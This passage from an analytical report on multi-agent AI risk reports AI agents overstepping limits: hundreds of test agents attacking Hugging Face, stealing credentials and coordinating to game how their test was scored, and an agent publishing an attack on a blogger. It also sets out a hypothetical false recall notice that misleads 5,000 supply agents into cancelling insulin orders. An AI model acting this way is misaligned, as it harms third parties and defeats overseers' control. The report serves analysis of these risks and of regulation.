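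In OpenAI's test, by contrast, Astra never went beyond its scope. OpenAI also says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests. A more capable model can therefore behave better, at least where its developer has looked for problems. OpenAI built the scope test around an incident it had just studied, so Astra's perfect score may reflect what it learned about that kind of situation. Its performance in AISI's simulation suggests that this learning did not carry over to every other kind.

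The results for Sol alone range from 3% to 48%. The tests counted different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but such a wide range suggests that an agent's situation greatly affects how often it misbehaves. A model has no fixed rate of misconduct that analysts could multiply by the number of agents.

### Whether more agents achieve more

Researchers can vary the number of agents in a controlled experiment, but not in the incident record. Most such experiments measure performance on ordinary work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models and four team designs. They limited teams and single agents to the same total number of steps. In one design, the agents worked independently and software joined their answers. The others had a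 coordinator, discussion among all the agents, or both.

| Task | Best team design compared with a single agent | Worst team design compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because their agents could look into different sources at the same time. In the planning game, each step depended on the last. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about who should do what. On command-line tasks, which are not in the table, independent agents gained 2% and teams with a coordinator lost 19%.

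Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks. If this holds more widely, better models will make large teams less useful for many jobs. Firms would not necessarily use fewer agents, since they can run many separate ones.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent failed at 40% of tasks, a ratio of 1.2 would mean that the team failed at 48%. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Those figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they overstate how much mistakes compounded among agents.

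Later studies disagree about whether teams are worth the extra computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only tied with a single agent, even when the team used two to three times as much computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that two multi-agent methods outperformed repeated answers from one model by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points with similar computation. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the least computation in groups of about eight.

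*PACE* (2026) traces some of the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to how researchers make the comparison fair. Kim and colleagues equalised the number of steps on tasks that require tools, while Tran and Kiela equalised the amount of reasoning on questions that take several steps to answer. Debating agents did better with a limit of 100 tokens, which was too short for either side to finish reasoning, but the single agent led from 1,000 tokens upwards.

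### When only the best attempt counts

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers of agents on 12 long tasks, including proving theorems, speeding up code and exploiting flaws in a browser. All the agents ran on the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and the researchers counted only the best result. Ten teams of ten, whose members could share notes, beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

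A formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is:

μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points and teams of ten averaged 79.0, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 8.5.

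| How 100 agents worked | Calculation | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 | 92.1 |

Ten times as many attempts added less than one standard deviation, while sharing notes raised the average by more than two. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it doesn't benefit from repeated attempts. Teams of 100 also scored lower on average than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers ran very large teams.

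These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. A company that uses agents for bookkeeping cares about how often they succeed, since every mistake harms the business. An attacker may need only one success in 100 attempts, provided the failures don't reveal the attack. More agents can therefore make an attack more dangerous even when they would do ordinary work less reliably.

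Using more agents can also partly make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, teams running on the small model beat five agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks where the researchers could compare them. But on the browser task, even teams of ten averaged only 5.40 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 3.75 for a single agent.

### Whether larger groups behave worse

Few experiments have tested whether larger groups are also more inclined to misbehave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion, given how many other agents held it. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the model's own leaning weakened. The study concludes that larger groups are at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as a group of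 50.

The Hugging Face attack looked somewhat like this. The share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent made a breakthrough. The agents that joined may have been following the majority, or they may each have judged that the project had become more promising. The experiment can't show which explanation is right for agents trying to pass a test, because its agents were choosing between opinions.

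*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied a simple coordination game and found that interaction could strengthen a model's biases, override them or create new ones. The effect of group size varied between models and did not increase steadily, but above a certain size, the simulations closely matched the predictions of a mathematical model. Murray expected more agents to make the world harder to analyse, but this result suggests that a large population of similar agents may be easier to predict than a small one, much as the pressure of a gas is easier to predict than the path of one molecule. Real agents have more varied tools and tasks than those in the game, so the result may not apply to them.

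### Rogue agents, loose limits or capable models

Cotra treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motivations. Her argument depends on the agents' capability and preferences. Their number made the attack bigger, but fewer, more capable agents with the same aims would also worry her.

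Others think that talk of rogue agents obscures human mistakes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In The New Indian Express, the software engineering researcher Karthik Vaidhyanathan recommends "bounded autonomy", in which agents act independently but people restrict what they can access, change or run. AISI's account of its own incident supports this view. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and nobody was watching the exercise live. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet.

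The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions to solve each task only in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Clearer instructions would not have been enough, so if bad configuration was the cause, the fault lay in what the agents could reach and how long they could run unwatched. War on the Rocks reports that unauthorised communication between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but the company did not understand its significance until a security alert in July.

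US banks are already treating autonomy as the problem. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported in November that several were restricting what their internal agents could access, and one source said banks were also limiting how long the agents could keep working. No bank had suffered such an incident. These restrictions can reduce risk without changing the model or the number of agents.

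But how much autonomy is safe may depend on capability, because permissions that are safe for one model can be dangerous for a more capable one. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, gave The New Indian Express the example of an agent that has to clean a house and may enter only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system might stop. A more capable one might look for a spare key, and a still more capable one might find another way in. Kanneganti's point was that the agent doesn't need evil intentions to do this.

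AISI had similarly judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Both this and the fact that five of the seven models in AISI's runs took no unsanctioned actions support the view that only highly capable models could have carried out the attacks of 2026. That view is plausible for sophisticated hacking but too strong for harm in general, since the agent that published an attack on The Shamblog's author needed little more than the ability to write and post an article.

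### Why the record cannot separate the variables

Number, autonomy and capability tend to rise together. Rising capability tends to bring more autonomy, as Morris and colleagues noted, and companies test their newest models in large numbers because those are the ones they most need to understand. The Hugging Face attackers were therefore numerous, highly autonomous and highly capable, while most agents that cause no trouble run in smaller numbers and have less autonomy and capability.

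Published incident reports leave out much of the information a comparison would require. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security. Only 12% of the reports, or about seven, gave the exact model and version, and fewer than a quarter fully disclosed the cause. METR's collection, which The Decoder describes, covers 44 incidents at four AI companies. Such lists also contain only failures. If 40 incidents involved the newest models, nobody could tell whether those models were unusually dangerous without knowing how many of their runs went well.

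The Hugging Face attack allows a better but incomplete comparison, because it involved two models in the same test at the same time. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol ran about 5% of the agents that OpenAI launched, agents on the two models were about equally likely to join in. If it ran half, agents on the unreleased model were about 19 times as likely to join in. OpenAI redacted some quantitative details about the launch, so outsiders can't calculate these rates.

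The variables may also work only in combination. The table gives made-up chances of a serious incident in one exercise.

| | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0% | 1% |
| Newer model | 2% | 30% |

Adding 999 agents raises the risk by one percentage point with the older model and by 28 points with the newer one. Switching to the newer model adds two points with one agent and 29 points with 1,000 agents. The 30% risk therefore depends on both number and capability, and reducing either would remove nearly all of it. If autonomy interacts with them in a similar way, the table would need a third dimension.

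### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could fill in such a table by running one simulated exercise many times, varying the model (older or newer), the running time (an hour or three days) and the agents (one, 1,000 that can't communicate, or 1,000 that can). Comparing the two large groups would separate the effect of collaboration from the effect of more attempts. The researchers would need to keep the share of impossible tasks constant and count attempted violations as well as successful ones, so that they didn't mistake greater skill for greater inclination.

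Existing studies cover only parts of this design. AISI's simulation varied the model, and Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the number of agents. They also tested running time on one task. Working for 12 hours instead of six raised an agent's average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same amount of computation and did better. But the task was harmless, and extra days could matter much more to agents looking for a way around a rule. Running time is also only one part of autonomy.

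The experiment would be expensive because a group of 1,000 communicating agents counts as a single observation. Their choices aren't independent, since if one misbehaves, the others may follow. Researchers would need about 60 groups of each kind to reliably distinguish a 10% chance of an incident from a 30% chance, which means 60,000 agents for each version that uses groups of 1,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July for one set of tests, so a large developer could probably afford this, but few outside researchers could.

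## How the choice of question changes forecasts

Until somebody runs such an experiment, people planning for AI have to rely on forecasts, and the best-known ones give a date for AGI. Most of the figures in circulation come from three organisations. Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results of the latest AI Impacts survey.

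| Event | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system (Metaculus) | About 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First "general" AI system (Metaculus) | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI does every task better and more cheaply than people (AI Impacts) | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
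| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The Metaculus dates appear to have moved a lot in a short time, since in July 2026 they were August 2028 and October 2032. But even revisions this large are small compared with the 71 years between the top and bottom rows.

### What each question requires

An old copy of Metaculus' weakly general question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that a single system must pass. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges mistake it for a person in conversation, get 90% on a set of language puzzles, match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus called such a system AGI in that copy but has since weakened the label.

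The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question on another forecasting site, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also do well on exam questions in many subjects, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

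80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other fields, so a system that could do every office job might fail because of the model car task. The criteria also don't test whether a system can work toward a goal over a long period, so one could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. This second fault matters more to Murray's argument, because autonomous agents could spread widely years before or after either Metaculus date.

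Both questions also require a "unified" system, not one cobbled together from sub-systems. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe would therefore probably never count, however capable it was.

Forecasts that use these labels can put superintelligence before the first "general" system. Metaculus asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" system. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't add up exactly, but the order may well result from the requirement that a "general" system assemble a model car.

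### All tasks or all occupations

Researchers gave very different forecasts for two similar AI Impacts questions. The first was when AI will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The second was when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first, but the researchers' median forecast for it was 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey aren't sure why.

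*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, discusses a similar gap in the previous survey. It says that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have read the question this way, but AI Impacts asks only whether machines able to do the work could be built, so anyone who allowed decades for hospitals and courts to adopt them was answering a different question.

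Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies put it into wide use, and when society measurably changes, which forecasters often treat as one event. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can change the answer by ten to fifteen years. For example, AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year.

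The sample is another source of doubt. AI Impacts got replies from only about 10% of the researchers it contacted, and it thinks the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026.

### A date with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is stricter than Metaculus's on office work and has no robotics requirement. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a different standard, beating "top human performance".

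The median of 2050 applies only if the event happens this century. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the chance that it happens by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the overall chance rises evenly between the institute's figures for 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. Reporting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore put the date about seven years too early and omit the 20% chance that it doesn't come before 2100.

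### Claims that AGI is already here

Some people consider all these dates too late. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers described GPT-3. He argues that earlier landmark systems each did one thing, while language models turned out to do many, and that "general" should be taken literally. He also has a strategic reason for his claim, which is that if AGI has arrived, the industry can no longer promise that utopia is near and has to answer for the products it sells now.

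Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more academic case in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they define general intelligence as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection. They object to definitions that require a machine to do almost everything a human can, because it isn't clear which human is meant. If the standard is all human experts combined, no individual person has general intelligence.

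Duraisamy admired the article, and it helped change his mind about whether AGI was a distraction. But he said only that a "jagged" version had arrived, expert at some tasks and poor at others, and wrote that AGI proper "isn't far away".

Other researchers disagree more sharply. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra's release. Of these researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even a random sample of this size would leave the 22.3% figure uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Still, the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already exists even though they had the same definition and could look at the same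 models.

### Events that nobody can confirm

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, which is difficult if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. When somebody created the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025. That day passed, and Metaculus still lists the question as open. One trader had bet against the date because the question requires a unified system and a test on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from the 1980s. A system that could do a lawyer's job might still leave the question unsettled because nobody had tested it properly on that game.

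Metaculus tries to avoid deadlock by accepting a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers or, in a dispute, a vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a majority of its panel. In both cases forecasters are partly predicting what the judges will decide. Such forecasts can still be useful, as when economists forecast recessions that a committee later declares. But that committee's standards are fairly stable, while AI experts may raise theirs as the technology improves. The forecast date would then move later even if the technology had progressed as expected.

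Forecasts of future judgements are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier account of its panel, after critics found an error involving a question that asked people to predict such a judgement.

Better definitions would help, but they wouldn't produce agreement. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked about specific achievements and found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could take over at least four-fifths of their own current work by then. Anthropic's employees see new models early and have a stake in their success, so the gap could reflect knowledge, optimism or both.

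*Why They Disagree* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arguments over existential risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. The two sides disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about definitions. One podcast is a narrow sample, but if the result holds more widely, replacing "AGI" with a better term would clear up confusion about dates without resolving most of the disagreement about danger.

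### What a forecast about agents would count

To answer Murray's question, a forecaster would instead have to estimate how many agents are running, how much they do without approval, how long they work unsupervised and how often they seriously depart from their instructions. The table gives made-up values for a single day.

| Quantity | Value | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 1 million | One agent may start ten others, and many registered agents do nothing |
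| Actions per agent | 200 | Sending 1,000 emails could count as one action or 1,000 |
| Share of actions without human approval | 40% | People approve requests without reading them |
| Chance that such an action is a serious departure | 1 in 10 million | Rates in tests vary greatly with the situation |

Multiplying the four estimates gives eight serious departures a day. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anything from one every ten days to about 650 a day. The calculation leaves out how long agents work unsupervised, which affects how long a departure continues before anybody notices.

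Forecasts about agents have their own problems of definition, and the public data are poor. Registrations at Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, were a poor guide to how many agents were active. They were also a poor guide to autonomy, because people had largely directed the activity there, according to security researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues.

Counts of harmful events can also mislead forecasters. Murray's expert study found in 2024 that AI was increasing the quantity of harm more than changing its kind, and that may still be true of most fraud. The attack on Hugging Face fits this finding less well. It involved stealing credentials, which is an old crime, but hundreds of agents also organised themselves to learn how their test was scored, which has no obvious precedent. A forecast that only scaled up the harms of 2024 would have missed this behaviour.

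### Why time horizons don't fill the gap

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to an established measure of agents. METR fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as software tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

The length of task an AI model can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the success rate follows a standard S-shaped curve, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour and 99% reliable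 only on tasks of about four minutes. A bank deciding which tasks to leave to an agent would care more about the four-minute figure than the 16-hour one.

Time horizons don't measure generality, because the tasks involve software and the result is only weak evidence about persuasion or biology. They also don't measure how many copies of the model are running, and they don't measure autonomy directly. Sixteen hours is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent works or how long anyone lets it work unwatched.

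In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give two reasons for no longer wanting to depend on time horizons. They forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, and nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer greatly changes the forecast.

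Lifland and colleagues prefer to look at how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and project it forward. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after one year and nine times as fast after two. This measure is closer to what Lifland and colleagues want to predict, but it doesn't cover agents outside those few companies.

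Their group, the AI Futures Project, followed this with a November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That forecast puts the intelligence explosion, the event that most worries threshold theorists, three years before the date Metaculus forecasts for the first "general" system.

A major advantage of forecasting time horizons rather than AGI is that forecasters soon find out how they did. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Mythos result came out before the survey closed and accounted for most of the growth they expected in the whole year. The median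 expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

### In defence of AGI dates

An AGI date can still be a useful summary of many trends, even if nobody should take the year literally. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The two questions produce very different dates, but both dates moved in the same direction. In the 2024 survey, the date for all tasks moved another five years earlier.

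Changes in a single series deserve less trust. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By August it had moved to July 2032, and it has since come back to November 2030. FutureSearch instead follows individual forecasters who have published several dates using similar definitions, which makes it easier to see when one of them has changed their mind about the technology.

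The summary also works better if AI improves at many tasks together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous progress and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. A single index can track such a broad rise quite well, but the findings don't support the idea that AGI will arrive on a particular day.

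The best argument for keeping capability in the forecast is that it affects how much harm agents can do. A million agents that approve refunds can waste a lot of money, while one agent that can design a virus could kill millions of people. Eight serious departures a day would do very different amounts of harm in the two cases. To forecast catastrophe, we need some measure of what agents can do as well as a count of them.

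An AGI date doesn't give the chance of catastrophe either, so forecasters need a separate question, and its wording matters again. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their question sets no five-year limit and includes outcomes in which people survive. Incentives may also affect the Metaculus forecast, because no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

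Some forecasts combine the two approaches by making one event conditional on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the chance of AI making six years of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% for experts on AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. Apparently it was the superforecasters' estimate that rose to 18% when the question assumed AI systems that outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That condition does not involve AGI, and people could check whether it had been met.

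## How the choice of question changes policy

Every rule about AI needs a trigger, a checkable condition that determines whom the rule applies to. Being able to check the condition matters even more in law than in forecasting, because somebody may go to prison if a court decides that it was met. People who worry about AGI tend to choose a level of capability as the trigger, while people who worry about agents tend to choose what an agent may do or how many agents there are.

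A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice of question. A firm with 12 employees runs 5,000 AI agents, each of which orders supplies for a different small clinic. The agents all use the same mid-sized model, which anyone can download, and each can place or cancel orders worth up to $2,000 without approval. Someone posts a false recall notice for insulin on a website the agents read, and all 5,000 cancel their clinics' orders.

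| What triggers the rule | Example | What it catches | What it misses | Does it cover the 5,000 agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | A ban on building superintelligence | Systems that are clearly past the line | Limited systems and disputed cases | No |
| The model or its developer | Extra duties above a set amount of training computation | The largest new models | Many copies of a smaller model | Almost certainly not |
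| What an agent may do | Approval and logs for agents that spend money | Agents with risky powers, however capable | Powers an agent obtains without permission | Yes |
| The number of agents | A ban on large swarms | Large groups with one owner | A single dangerous agent | Yes |
| Nothing | Reserve stocks of medicine | Failures that nobody predicted | Disasters that people can't recover from | It protects the clinics |

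### Rules that wait for AGI or superintelligence

The best-known AGI trigger was in Microsoft's early contract with OpenAI, which excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off by applying a vague term. In October 2025 the companies still didn't define AGI, but they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved it. They also made the declaration less important by replacing much of the trigger with dates. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

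The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. To write the prohibition into law, lawmakers would have to define "essentially all" more precisely.

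Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write such a law in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains. A system that equalled people in 40% of domains might be illegal under the first definition but would be legal under the second. Since some researchers believe AI already has general intelligence, the first might ban products now on sale. The difference matters because a violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

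Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, which is close to Carlsmith's threshold and needs no definition of AGI. The summary uses the plural "AI systems", so it might also apply to a network of limited agents. But regulators can't safely test whether a system could overthrow the government by letting it try, so they would have to rely on tests of narrower skills. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

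President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Despite the title, its commitments apply to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so nobody has to decide whether a model is superintelligent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

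Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is also voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

An executive order issued the same day directed the government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If that definition covers all AI, it will include even spam filters, while Sanders and Casar use almost the same term for something nobody would be allowed to build.

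None of these measures would help the clinics. Supporters of the measures can fairly answer that a ban on superintelligence has a different purpose. A more serious objection is that a rule triggered by AGI would take effect while people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, and when the developer had the most to lose by admitting that it had.

### Rules that start with the model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a much lower bar for generality than AGI. It applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, without a theory of intelligence.

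The clinics' agents fall well below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

The threshold ignores how many copies are running, but counting the computation they use would not help much. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 5,000 agents processed a million tokens a day, together they would use about 1.1 × 10²³ operations a year. Even with the training total included, the firm would take about 75 years to reach the threshold. Computation is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are running or how much harm they could do.

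The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But the extra duties would fall on the model's developer, who may not know of the firm that runs the agents.

American states have also used developer size. California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 ties its audits to developer size. At the federal level, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

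These rules exempt small companies and focus on the few that build the most capable models. That makes sense if dangerous skills appear in those models first, as AISI's test runs suggest.

However, the advantage doesn't last. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than the clinics' model. Smaller models can also make up some of the difference by working in teams, as in the experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these systems, but it would burden many developers whose models do nothing dangerous.

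### Rules about what an agent may do

In Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, instead proposes basing an agent's safeguards on its authority. He means concrete powers such as running code, spending money or changing infrastructure. An assistant that summarises memos would need few safeguards. An agent that could log in to a company's live systems would need limited credentials, detailed logs, a reliable way to shut it down, and human approval for actions with large effects. Tsipursky argues that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can or can't reach a protected database.

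Such a rule would cover the clinics' agents, since they spend money, but it would have to require approval for only some of their actions. If each agent placed 20 orders a day and a person took 30 seconds to check each one, the firm would need about 104 people working eight-hour days. Requiring approval only to cancel orders for essential medicines would take much less staff time. There would be few requests on most days, and on the morning of the false recall an employee would probably notice the problem after the first dozen.

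In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues recommend making agents easier to trace with identifiers, which show that an agent is involved in an interaction, and logs of what the agent does. With identifiers, the insulin suppliers could see that every cancellation came from the same firm and call to ask why. Otherwise, they would see 5,000 clinics apparently deciding, one after another, that the recall was real. Detailed logs would reduce privacy, however, because they would also record what each clinic buys.

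Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. Other developers and agents could learn from a certificate how an agent behaves. One certificate might cover all 5,000 copies, which would keep costs down for a small firm. But it would describe only a single agent's behavior, and the danger in this case comes from all the copies doing the same reasonable thing at once.

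Official guidance on agents is mostly voluntary so far. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents.

However, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues argue in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* that a company keeps all its existing legal duties when it delegates work to AI. So the small firm could be liable for the missing insulin under ordinary contract law, though a lawsuit would come too late for a patient who needed it that week. They also recommend treating agents somewhat like employees, with limits on their authority, realistic tests of whether they respect those limits, and suspension if they don't.

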